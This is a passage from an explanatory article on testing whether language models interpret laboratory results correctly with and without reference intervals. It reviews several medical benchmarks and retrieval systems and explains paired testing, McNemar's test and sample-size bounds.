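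On the real scenarios, the models earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings but only 16.5% for matching them to evidence. To earn the evidence points, an answer had to state the applicable rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A correct answer therefore lost points if it cited no source or relied on an equivalent foreign guideline. The 16% score for clinical recommendations is harder to attribute to the test's design, but no physicians took the test, so there is no human score to compare it with.

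These reports kept their units and reference intervals, so missing intervals cannot explain the low scores. The models often had to supply formulas and decision limits themselves. For example, one item on scarring in a fatty liver gives liver enzymes with their intervals, but assessing the risk also requires the fibrosis-4 index and its cut-offs. The index combines age, two enzymes and the platelet count. Models earned 39% of the points for calculations of this kind. A prompt can therefore contain every reference interval and still lack the values the diagnosis depends on.

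The grader was again a language model. On 159 real scenarios, it agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues, but this check used answers from only one of the ten systems. Scores also rose with length, by about 0.06 for every additional 1,000 characters when the researchers asked two models for shorter or longer answers.

### Which version took the test

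Yang tested all three models on 11 August 2025, three days after GPT-5's release. The study appeared in 2026, when Zhao and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.6. A newer model will often do better, but a buyer cannot assume that it makes the same kinds of mistakes or follows a doctor's suspicion to the same degree.

Knowing the model's name is also not enough to interpret a score. Yang sent the prompts to the models through a programming interface and fixed the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary, at 0.3. A hospital's chatbot may use the same model with different settings, added instructions or a web search. In Med Evidence Bench, the researchers ran most systems through such an interface but used OpenEvidence through its website. They also ran each item only once, so the scores do not show whether the results are repeatable. Anyone approving a tool should ask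 for the exact version, the date and the settings, and for a new test whenever one of them changes.

### Would better benchmarks close the gap?

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between test scores and real use comes from unstated assumptions, not poor benchmarks. The paper distinguishes two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation with the model, such as who writes the question and whether it contains all the facts. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient follows the advice, and no set of questions and answers can check them.

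They treat the gap as a sum:

performance in use − performance on the benchmark = Σ Γ

Each Γ is the contribution of one assumption. One example is a trial in which members of the public consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when they worked alone from complete descriptions written by doctors. This fell to 83% with questions written by the users and to 64% in a conversation of several messages. The people in the trial, who had to reach their own conclusion, were right only 34% of the time. Of the 61-point drop, task assumptions account for 31 points (12 + 19) and outcome assumptions for 30.

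These numbers only partly support the argument. If changes to the benchmark could remove 31 of 61 points, benchmark design is a large part of the problem. The other 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything the two task assumptions failed to capture. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps and that the split may not hold elsewhere.

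Their distinction between task assumptions and outcomes is still useful when reference values are missing. Researchers can test a task assumption, such as the prompt containing the reference interval, by deleting the interval, without recruiting patients. They need a study of people to measure an outcome, such as whether someone skips an appointment after a chatbot wrongly calls a result normal.

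Raman and colleagues also propose a "BenchmarkCard", on which designers state the assumptions behind their test and users judge whether each one holds in their own setting. The card below applies the idea to the blood count study, taking as the setting a chatbot into which patients type their results.

| Question | Blood count study | Does it hold for the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the input? | Clinicians and the laboratory | No, patients write it |
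| Was the information complete? | Intervals, alerts and a suspected disease included | Often not |
| How many messages? | One | No, usually several |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model's top diagnosis counts as the answer | No, the patient decides what to do |
| What did the researchers measure? | Agreement with the final diagnosis, and physicians' ratings | Only in part, since the patient needs the right care |

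Nobody has yet shown that these cards lead to better decisions, as their inventors admit. But filling one in takes little time, and here it would stop a buyer from applying the 93% to patients at home.

Other researchers are more optimistic about improving the benchmarks. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should validate benchmarks as psychologists validate a test for depression. One check is whether the score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. For an exam-based benchmark, researchers could match each question to the records of similar patients and see whether models that do well on the questions also diagnose the patients correctly. Another check is whether the questions cover the conditions and kinds of patients that a hospital sees. When Alaa and colleagues tried such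 checks on popular benchmarks, they found significant gaps.

Checklists serve the same purpose. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. They judged that 88% did nothing about contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They also judged that 89% did not test whether answers survive changes to the input, 91% did not test how a model handles uncertainty, and only 38% used highly realistic scenarios. None of the 46 criteria mentions reference values, although a reviewer could raise them when assessing changes to the input. *Measuring what matters* (2025) offers a more general checklist, based on 445 articles about language model benchmarks.

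To avoid contamination, *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from newly published case reports and updates them twice a year. The best of 26 models solved 35.7% of the cases. But journals tend to publish unusual cases, so this score may understate accuracy on ordinary ones. Yang's score probably overstates it, because the blood counts were selected to be clear-cut.

Another option is to evaluate a tool in daily use. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) proposes tracking whether clinicians accept a live system's answers, and cites a review of 519 studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. Acceptance is an imperfect measure because a clinician who also lacks the right reference interval may accept a wrong answer.

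Both sides consider benchmarks necessary, so they disagree less than it seems. Benchmarks cost little to run, put no patient at risk, and give every model the same cases. They are also better for ruling models out than for approving them. A model that does badly when given the reference intervals, the alerts and the doctor's suspicion is unlikely to do well without them. But a good score does not show how well the model will do when the user supplies less, as a study of hospital patients with abdominal pain also found.

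This screening works only if the test resembles the job. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, scored 17% higher than the general model it came from across eight mostly exam-style benchmarks, but 27% lower on MR-Bench. A hospital that screened the two on exam questions would have kept the one that did worse on MR-Bench. Low scores need checking too, because a model can lose points for leaving out a citation that nobody requested. If a tool's users may omit reference intervals, the natural next step after screening is to rerun the same cases with the intervals deleted.

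## Testing a model with and without the reference values

A paired test runs the model on the same cases twice, once with the reference values in the prompt and once without, and compares the answers case by case. Because both runs use the same patients, a difference between them can't be due to one group being harder to diagnose. The test needs only past cases for which the clinic knows the right answer.

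A model may make an error because it remembered the wrong interval or because it misread the right one. Supplying the interval corrects only the first fault. The test has to distinguish between the two, because a change in overall accuracy does not show which one occurred.

### Choosing the cases

A good share of the test cases should have results close to a limit of the normal range, because reference values matter most for borderline results. In *LLMonFHIR*, physicians reviewed an app that answers patients' questions about their health records. The app mostly interpreted laboratory ranges accurately, but it described some results as excessively high when they were only slightly outside the normal range.

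Here, a result is close to the threshold if it falls between two limits a model might plausibly use. The cases below apply this definition to haemoglobin and use WHO's cut-offs for anaemia to determine the correct answers.

| Patient | Result | Right limit (g/L) | Right reading | Error the case can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 90 g/L | 130 | Anaemia | Only a gross error |
| Man | 133 g/L | 130 | No anaemia | Using a limit of 140 from another source |
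| Woman, second trimester | 108 g/L | 105 | No anaemia | Using the limit for women who are not pregnant |
| Woman living at 2,700 metres | 130 g/L | 138 | Anaemia | Ignoring altitude |
| Child aged 3 | 112 g/L | 110 | No anaemia | Using an adult limit |
| Man | 14.5 g/dL | 130 | No anaemia | Comparing 14.5 with 130 |

The clinic has to decide which answers count as correct before it runs the test, because flagging the man at 133 g/L is defensible in general but wrong for a clinic that uses the WHO reference values.

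The test set also needs people without the disease so that the clinic can measure specificity. The clinic should report accuracy separately for borderline and clear-cut cases. If borderline cases make up half of the test set but only a tenth of the clinic's work, a single accuracy figure will make the model look worse than it would be in use.

### Writing and repeating the prompts

The two versions of each prompt should be identical apart from the reference values, because small changes in wording can alter the answers. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on the records of hospital patients with abdominal pain. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered one model's accuracy on gallbladder inflammation by 10.6 percentage points. Reordering the examination, laboratory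 and imaging results changed another model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. These were older models, but a difference in wording between the two versions could still be mistaken for an effect of the missing reference values.

Deleting the interval also means deleting everything that gives it away, such as "H" and "L" flags, analyzer alerts and comments like "mildly low".

A third version of the prompt, with a deliberately altered interval, is worth adding. If the upper limit is raised from 4.0 to 5.0, the model should change its reading of a 4.5 result from high to normal. If the reading stays the same, the model is relying on internal knowledge even when it has the clinic's interval, and supplying the interval will not help much.

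Each prompt should describe one patient, start a new conversation and use the same settings as the finished tool. The clinic should send each prompt about ten times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Scoring five steps separately

To interpret a result without its reference interval, a model has to recall the possible limits, choose the one that applies to the patient, match the units, compare the result with the limit and make the diagnosis. The table shows these steps for a woman in her second trimester whose haemoglobin is 10.8 g/dL.

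| Step | Right answer | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the limits | WHO's cut-offs, including 105 g/L for the second trimester | Stating a cut-off that WHO does not use |
| Pick the limit for this patient | 105 g/L | Picking 120, for women who are not pregnant |
| Match the units | 10.8 g/dL is 108 g/L | Comparing 10.8 with 105 |
| Compare | 108 is above 105 | Calling 108 low |
| Draw the diagnosis | No anaemia | Diagnosing anaemia from a normal result |

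Checking only the final diagnosis can miss an earlier mistake. If this woman's haemoglobin were 125 g/L, a model using the wrong limit of 120 would still correctly find no anaemia.

A tester can check each step separately by giving the model the correct results of all earlier steps. To test comparison, for example, the tester gives the number and the correct interval in the same unit and asks only whether the number is low, normal or high. This method is cleaner than asking the model to write out its steps, because that request may itself improve the answers, and the written steps may not match how the model reached its conclusion.

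Scoring a model's recall requires a rule for how far off a recalled limit may be. For a man's haemoglobin, a tolerance of 20% would accept anything from 104 to 156 g/L, a range that includes the cut-off for a woman in her second trimester. A stricter rule is to accept a recalled limit only if it classifies all the test cases for that group of patients correctly.

The last step can require more than one comparison. A model that diagnoses diabetes from a single fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL has compared the value correctly, but the diagnosis usually requires a second abnormal result.

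When the prompt gives the right reference interval in the same unit as the result, the model doesn't have to do the first three steps. A model that does well with the interval and badly without it is therefore failing at one of those steps. If it does badly both times, at least part of the problem is in comparison or diagnosis.

### How well models recall an interval

In *LabQAR*, Bhasuran, Jin and colleagues compiled 550 reference ranges for 363 laboratory tests from authoritative medical sources. The dataset includes multiple-choice questions and records the specimen type and other factors that affect interpretation. They used it to test how well five models, including Llama 3.1 and three OpenAI models, could predict the reference range and classify a result as low, normal or high. GPT-4o did best.

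Testing the two tasks separately is a good design for a clinic to copy, because it distinguishes a model's recall of reference ranges from its ability to compare results with them. The ranking is of little use to a buyer now, because all five models are old and the best of them may still not be good enough for patients. Choosing a range from a list is also easier than producing one.

Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, tested whether models give the same interval every time. They asked three older versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) for the reference limits of common laboratory tests in a hypothetical 30-year-old, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg. Each prompt named the test, the specimen and the patient's sex, and asked for only a lower limit, an upper limit and a unit. They sent each prompt 100 times per session, in two sessions a day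 for five days, for a total of 726,000 requests across the three models.

They could analyse 246,842 of the resulting intervals, covering 47 tests. The median coefficient of variation was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper limit. The coefficients varied widely between tests, with the middle half running from 7.4% to 129% for lower limits and from 4.5% to 45.3% for upper limits. Lower limits may have higher coefficients partly because the coefficient divides by the mean, so the same absolute spread gives a larger percentage when the limit is close to zero.

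The newer models were more consistent. At the upper limit, the median coefficient for GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than twice that for GPT-4 and nearly four times that for GPT-4o. The patient's sex made no significant difference.

For tests that still lack standardization, the coefficients were three times as high at the lower limit as for well-standardized tests, and more than twice as high at the upper limit. Tumour markers such as CA 19-9 were among the tests with inconsistent limits. Meyer and colleagues think the models probably had little good training data on these tests. The models may also have been reproducing real differences between laboratory methods, since the prompt did not specify a method.

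A low coefficient can be misleading too. Blood pH was among the steadiest tests, but its usual interval is only about 7.35 to 7.45. A 1% error in either limit would be about 0.07, which is most of the interval's width. For a local test, it is better to compare the spread of the recalled limits with the width of the interval than with the mean.

### What the repeatability study left out

The analysis left out about two-thirds of the replies. The largest group left out, 410,645 requests, covered 75 tests for which the unit was written the same way in fewer than 80% of the repeats. Some of these differences were trivial, such as "liter" and "litre". But Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this 80% cutoff probably removed the tests with the most variable units, so the published figures may understate the problem.

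Unit errors in the replies could be serious. One reply gave the haematocrit interval as 0.36 to 0.45%, but those numbers are fractions, and the correct percentages are 36 to 45%. Another started with a plausible range of 50 to 200 nanograms per millilitre for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, but then multiplied both limits by the patient's weight to get 3,500 to 14,000. A patient with a dangerously high level would look undertreated against that range.

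The analysis also excluded the 8% of replies that were in the wrong format, three-quarters of which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of these replies were sensible. One explained that the limits for angiotensin-converting enzyme depend on the laboratory's method and told the user to consult the laboratory that ran the test. This counted as a failure under the format rule, although Meyer and colleagues want chatbots to refuse when the user leaves out the reference interval. A clinic that scores replies automatically should count such answers separately.

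Most importantly, the researchers did not check the intervals against correct ones, so the coefficient measures only repeatability. A model that gave the same wrong limit every time would have had a perfect coefficient of zero. Poor repeatability does guarantee some errors, though, because if a model gives five different upper limits for the same patient and test, at most one can match the laboratory's.

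No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on a 2026 model. Current models are probably steadier, given the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, but how much steadier is unknown. Yang's study of GPT-5 doesn't measure this, because its prompts always included the reference intervals.

### What an unsteady limit does to a patient

Suppose a model's stated upper limit for some test averages 4.0, with a coefficient of variation of 15.8%, and the stated limits follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is then 0.158 × 4.0 = 0.632. A patient has a result of 4.5, which is high by the average limit. The model will call it normal whenever the limit it states is above 4.5. That limit is

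(4.5 − 4.0) / 0.632 = 0.79

standard deviations above the average, and about 21% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The patient would hear that the result is normal about one time in five.

The next table repeats the calculation for other results and for the steadier and less steady tests in Meyer's study.

| Patient's result | Called normal, coefficient 4.5% | Called normal, coefficient 15.8% | Called normal, coefficient 45.3% |
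|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 29% | 44% | 48% |
| 4.5 | 0.3% | 21% | 39% |
| 5.0 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 29% |
| 6.0 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 13% |

Even a steady model is unreliable for results very close to the limit. An unsteady model is also unreliable for results that no laboratory would consider borderline. Real answers probably cluster on a few round numbers instead of following a bell curve, so the actual percentages would change in jumps.

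This is also why each prompt is repeated. A single run has a 79% chance of correctly flagging the result of 4.5, in which case the clinic would not notice the problem. The chance that ten runs all flag it is only about 9%.

### Misreading a range that the prompt supplies

Hager and colleagues tested whether models could compare laboratory results with a reference range when given both. They asked three versions of Llama 2, a Meta model with downloadable weights, whether each result was below, within or above the range. They could not test GPT-4 because the patient database's rules did not allow them to send records to OpenAI or Google.

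| Model | Low results classified correctly | High results classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so two of these six figures are worse than guessing. The mistakes seem to have affected diagnosis too. Diagnostic accuracy generally rose when Hager and colleagues removed every normal result from the prompt, so that the models no longer had to identify the abnormal ones.

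The three models were also less accurate when they had to request information than when they received all of it. Accuracy across four abdominal diseases fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, and by 11 to 13 percentage points for the other two.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because current models handle numbers far better. Llama 2's failure to tell whether a number was inside a range is not a reason to reject a current model. Comparing values with ranges is still worth including in a local test, because it is the easiest step to score and a failure there would undermine the later steps. DeepSeek R1 misread a supplied threshold as recently as Yang's study.

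### When a scale does not help

Reference values can also be part of a clinical scale, in which an assessor rates several items, adds up the ratings and compares the total with a cut-off. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (Lin, Rasool and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scales help chatbots diagnose aphasia (a language disorder that usually follows brain damage), autism and depression from speech transcripts.

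In one part of the study, the chatbot first classified every participant directly. With the scale, it rated the items and the researchers applied the cut-off. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy without the scale, then with it. The bottom row shows the accuracy a program would get by giving everyone the more common label.

| Model | Aphasia | Autism | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.7% → 29.3% | 50.0% → 42.7% | 33.3% → 56.0% |
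| GPT-4o | 56.1% → 49.7% | 42.1% → 49.1% | 62.3% → 70.9% |
| o3 | 49.0% → 55.5% | 60.3% → 43.6% | 59.5% → 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% → 66.1% | 48.5% → no ratings | 61.6% → 54.0% |
| Same label for everyone | 67.0% | 56.4% | 70.4% |

Accuracy rose in six comparisons and fell in five. Only two of the 23 results were higher than the bottom row, and one of those means little, because GPT-4o with the scale reached 70.9% for depression by classifying all 133 people in the comparison group correctly and finding only one or two of the 56 patients. The published table lists its sensitivity as 43%, which is impossible given the other figures. In the autism test, o3 with the scale labeled everyone autistic.

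Lin and colleagues report a significant improvement on aphasia for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but according to their table, they did not run a significance test for Gemini.

The researchers applied the cut-offs themselves. The model's task was to produce the measurement, and it failed at this, so the result doesn't show that cut-offs are useless to a language model. Some ratings followed repeating sequences such as 3, 2, 1, 0, and different people often received identical ratings. Lin and colleagues had uploaded each dataset as a single file, and the aphasia file covered 1,067 participants. They acknowledge that this may have hindered the models and that many transcripts contained too little information to rate every item. For instance, a questionnaire about social preferences is hard to complete from a description of a picture.

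In the other part of the study, the chatbots wrote programs to classify the transcripts. These programs did better on aphasia, where o3's reached 83.5% with or without the scale. The programs did not apply the cut-offs. For autism and depression, they often counted keywords, labelled the counts as ratings and fed them into a statistical classifier.

A clinic that tests a scale should compare the model's item ratings with a clinician's before it looks at the diagnoses, because if the ratings are close to random, the choice of cut-off makes no difference.

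### Comparing the two runs

Suppose a clinic runs 200 cases, and the model is right in 180 with the reference values and in 170 without them.

| | Right without the values | Wrong without the values |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the values | 165 | 15 |
| Wrong with the values | 5 | 15 |

McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse such a table. It sets aside the 180 cases in which the two runs were both right or both wrong, because they favour neither run, and looks at the remaining 20. If the values made no difference, each of these 20 cases would be equally likely to favour either run, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 is then 4.1%, just under the customary threshold of 5%. With more disagreements, a simple formula is accurate enough:

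χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

b and c are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%. In the example, the value is (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5.0.

An unpaired test would treat the two runs as separate groups of 200 patients, compare 90% with 85%, get a p-value of 0.13 and miss the difference. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) used an unpaired test on 1,000 hospital admissions, where giving GPT-4o a document of reference ranges raised the share of diagnoses it found by an average of 0.8%. Ignoring the pairing probably wasted some information. But the test also treated several diagnoses from the same patient as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

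If a clinic prompts the model ten times on each of 200 cases, its sample size is still 200, not 2,000. Before analyzing the results, the clinic should reduce the ten answers for each case to one, for example by taking the most common, and separately record how often the answers differed.

When a study tests many models or steps, one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) therefore combines McNemar's test with a correction for the number of comparisons. The study tested 14 models on up to 1,664 questions from the records of 183 patients and found no significant differences among the best models. A buyer could reasonably choose among them by cost or privacy.

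Someone should also read the five cases that the model got wrong only when it had the reference values. These errors may be due to chance, but the clinic may also have supplied an interval for the wrong group or in the wrong unit.

### How many cases a local test needs

Fewer than six disagreements can't give a significant result in McNemar's test, even if they all point the same way. A clinic needs about 30 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting a three-to-one split like the one above. If the two runs disagree in one case out of ten, the clinic needs about 300 cases. A set with more borderline results will produce more disagreements and can be smaller.

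A different calculation applies when the model makes no mistakes at all. Zero errors in a test does not mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n,

which is the upper 95% bound on the error rate. After 30 perfect cases, the model could still be wrong about one time in ten.

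| Cases tested | Upper bound, no errors | Upper bound, one error | Upper bound, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The bound holds only for the mix of cases in the test. If a model makes no errors on 300 cases and 20 of them involve children, the bound for children is 3/20, or 15%, so a clinic that sees many children needs more of them in the test set. Repeated runs do not count as extra cases here either, so 30 cases run ten times still give a bound of 10%.

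With 300 cases, two versions of each prompt and ten repeats, the test takes 6,000 requests, less than 1% of the number in Meyer's study. Most of the work is establishing the right answer for each case, including the reference interval that applied to that patient on the day of the test.

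## Supplying the missing values from outside the model

If a paired test shows that a model does worse without the reference values, the developer has to supply them from outside. The best source is the interval printed on the patient's report, because it comes from the laboratory that ran the test. A table held by the local laboratory is next best, followed by a published source and, last, an interval estimated by a statistical model. With any of these sources, the developer can also ask the user for facts such as age, sex and pregnancy, and use ordinary code to compare the result with the interval.

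| Route | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interval on the patient's report | A user who copies it, with the unit | It may be one range for all adults |
| Local laboratory's table | The current table and the patient's details | It goes out of date, or another laboratory ran the test |
| Retrieval from a published source | A search that finds the right entry | The search misses the entry, or the range suits another method or population |
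| Questions to the user | A list of the facts that change each range | The tool asks for the wrong facts, or the user doesn't know them |
| Comparison by code | Result, unit and limits in separate fields | Mistakes in the fields pass straight through |
| Statistical estimate | Several earlier results and a population interval | Old illness looks normal, or the history is too short |

None of these routes helps with a test that has no norms anywhere.

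### The patient's report and the laboratory's table

A printed interval can still be too general. Wang and colleagues point out that patient portals usually show one range for everybody. They give the normal red cell count as 4.7 to 6.1 million per microlitre for men and 4.2 to 5.4 million for women. If a portal merged these into 4.2 to 6.1, a woman's count of 5.6 million would appear normal although it is above the range for women. A tool should therefore record whether the printed interval is specific to the patient's sex and age, and consult the laboratory's table if it isn't.

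Users also mistype results. In *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) describe a safeguard that their company, Hippocratic AI, built into a system for non-diagnostic phone calls with patients. Besides the normal range, the software stores a much wider "plausible range". For systolic blood pressure, the normal range is 90 to 120 and the plausible range is 60 to 250. The system treats a reading of 125 as slightly high, but asks a patient who reports 500 to check the number. A reading such as 190 is plausible but worrying, so another part of the system decides whether to transfer the call to a nurse. A plausible range would also catch a haemoglobin entered as 14.5 grams per litre instead of 14.5 grams per decilitre, but it would miss a result that was wrong by only 10%.

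A tool inside a hospital can take the reference interval directly from a table in the laboratory's system. Each row should give the test, specimen, method, unit, limits, patient group, and the interval's start and end dates. When the laboratory changes its method, it should add a row and keep the old one, so that the tool still compares older results with the interval that applied at the time.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, warn that an AI model validated in one laboratory may do worse in another because laboratories collect and measure samples differently. A local table of reference values has to be accurate and under version control, and even then it doesn't fit results from other laboratories.

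Besides age and sex, the patient's record can supply medications, which a reference range alone would leave out. In one example from Mukherjee and colleagues, a patient taking levothyroxine reports a level of 5.5 for TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The software passes on the normal range of 0.4 to 5, along with the information that the value is a little high and that levothyroxine can lower TSH.

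### Lab-AI, step by step

When neither the report nor the laboratory supplies an interval, the tool can search a published source. Lab-AI, which Wang and colleagues built for patients, works in five steps:

1. **Store.** The researchers copied the "Normal Results" section of each laboratory test entry in MedlinePlus into a database.
2. **Index.** An OpenAI program turned each entry into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
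3. **Search.** The tool converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the two entries whose numbers are closest to it.
4. **Ask.** If the range depends on facts about the patient, the tool offers a multiple-choice question.
5. **Answer.** The language model receives the retrieved entries and the user's choices, and writes out the range.

The researchers started with 566 tests and kept the 122 mentioned earlier, mostly on blood or urine. The 82 tests with a single range gave one question each, and the other 40 gave 130 questions, one for each combination of factors, for a total of 212. For example, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a sign of inflammation, needed four questions because its range depends on sex and on whether the patient is over or under 50.

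A separate experiment tested whether the model could list the factors that change each range. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of listed factors that were correct with the share of correct factors that the model listed. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo, the best of the three models with retrieval.

| Task | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Published gain |
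|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the factors (F1) | 0.710 | 0.948 | 33.5% |
| Giving the range, by question | 91 of 212 (0.429) | 211 of 212 (0.995) | 132% |
| Giving the range, averaged by test | 0.496 | 0.992 | 100% |

The gains are relative, so 132% means 0.995 is 2.32 times 0.429. With retrieval, the model made only one error, on a stain for certain bacteria. It replied "N/A" when the right answer was that the laboratory found none.

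The grading was stricter for answers with retrieval, which had to match MedlinePlus exactly. Answers without retrieval counted as right if they matched any of several references. Some of the 121 wrong answers were probably close to a published range, so the score of 0.429 doesn't mean that all 121 would have misled a patient.

The more serious problem is that the retrieved text and the answer key came from the same MedlinePlus pages. The 0.995 therefore shows that the model looks up and copies a range faithfully, but not that the range suits the laboratory that tested the patient. Two instruments that give different ferritin results for the same sample need different limits, but Lab-AI would return the same range for both and be marked correct both times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ranges differ between laboratories and plan to let patients enter their own laboratory's ranges.

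The test was also easier than real use. The questions stated the patient's sex or age where it mattered, so a factor the model had overlooked in the first experiment could not cause an error in the second. None of the 212 questions included a patient's result, so the model never had to decide whether one was normal.

### Does a retrieved range improve diagnosis?

Sarvari and Al-fagih, who ran the study of 1,000 hospital admissions discussed earlier, work for Rhazes AI, a company in this business. They took their reference ranges from a list by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). GPT-4o diagnosed each patient three times with the list and three times without it. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers with the hospital's diagnostic codes.

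The grader first excluded every diagnosis it judged impossible to infer from the record. For example, nobody can diagnose an irregular heartbeat without a heart tracing, and the records had none. This is reasonable, but it removed most of the material, leaving about 5,500 diagnoses out of roughly 14,400 codes in each run. The hit rate is the share of the remaining diagnoses that the model found, so false alarms don't lower it.

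| | Without retrieved ranges | With retrieved ranges |
|---|---|---|
| All counted diagnoses, three runs | 14,966 of 16,321 (91.7%) | 15,270 of 16,517 (92.5%) |
| Osmolality disorders | 146 of 226 (65%) | 163 of 228 (71%) |

Over three runs of 1,000 patients, the model missed 1,355 diagnoses without the ranges and 1,247 with them, or one fewer for every 28 patients. Disorders of osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood) should be a favourable case because the list gives the normal values. The model with retrieval still missed more than a quarter of these disorders.

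The statistical evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Those values, below 0.006 overall and 0.058 for osmolality, match a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, the paper's stated default, gives about 0.012 and 0.12. The overall p-value also counts the same patients three times. If each patient counted once, the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.15 in this unpaired test.

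The gain from retrieval was significant only when the grader also had the reference ranges. Giving the grader the ranges lowered the score of GPT-4o's original answers from 93.0% to 91.7%, a bigger change than retrieval made. A grader with the right ranges may catch more errors, but if it uses the same list as the model, it may also give higher scores to answers that follow the list, even if the list doesn't suit the hospital. No clinician checked the grading. When reviewers asked whether the ranges suited the patients, *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2025) stated only that the study used the latest ABIM list.

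The small gain is consistent with the large one for Lab-AI because the tasks differ. Lab-AI's task was to give the range itself. A hospital patient's results are often far outside any range, and the record contains other clues, so diagnosis depends less on knowing the exact range.

### When the search misses the range

The search may also have limited the gain. Sarvari and Al-fagih divided the ABIM list into 32 passages and gave the model only the 10 that most resembled the patient's record. The prompt for a patient with abnormal sodium could therefore lack the sodium range. The selection varied between patients and even between runs.

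The whole list of reference ranges is about 22,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and Sarvari and Al-fagih note that some models already accept a million, so there was little need to select passages from it. Selecting passages cut the cost of the input by about two-thirds, but a developer could save more by looking up each test by name or code. If the record contains a sodium result, the software fetches the sodium row. If there is no such row, the software can detect that the range is missing, whereas a similarity search returns the 10 closest passages even if none of them contains the range.

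An experiment with a cancer guideline also suggests that better search would help. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without retrieval. Retrieval cut the share of answers with invented or false content from 42% to 4%. Accuracy on a five-point scale rose by 0.64 points on average, but the improvement was not significant for the two strongest models, DeepSeek and GPT-5. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it averaged 4.96 out of 5 with no false content. Another language model graded the answers for accuracy and errors. A guideline is also harder to search than a table of reference values, where supplying the correct entry directly is usually easy.

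### Asking for age, sex or pregnancy

To use a table of intervals, a tool must identify which row applies. Lab-AI relied on the language model to work out what to ask, with mixed results. Retrieval raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.592 to 0.808, but the model still added factors that MedlinePlus did not list for the range, such as birth weight for a hormone test. GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.311 with retrieval, partly because it listed "female" and "male" as separate factors alongside sex. Even GPT-4-turbo with retrieval omitted sex as a factor in the range for progesterone.

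It is safer to list the facts each test requires beside that test in the table. The software can then look up what to ask, and the language model only has to phrase the question. If the patient's record already has the answer, the software can get it from the record.

The software can also skip questions that would not change how the result is interpreted. A haemoglobin of 150 g/L is above all five of the WHO cut-offs for anaemia discussed earlier, which run from 105 to 138, and a result of 90 is below all five. A result of 118 is above some and below others, so the software has to ask. If the user doesn't know the answer, the software should not use the cut-off for a typical adult without saying so.

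### Leaving the comparison to code

Once the result and the right cut-off are in the same unit, a program can compare them in one line of code. For the pregnant woman in the earlier five-step example, code would convert the units, choose the cut-off and compare the result with it. The language model would receive the conclusion with the numbers and explain it.

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to prefer code. It tested 17 models on 1,624 questions about patients' vital signs. Some questions asked for a single value. Others asked when a vital sign first crossed a threshold or reached its highest or lowest point, or how many readings met a condition. The models received the same readings in two forms, as structured data and in the wording of real clinical notes.

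| Task | GPT-5, structured data | GPT-5, clinical notes | GPT-4.1-mini, structured data | GPT-4.1-mini, clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Find a threshold crossing or an extreme | 86.7% | 72.2% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
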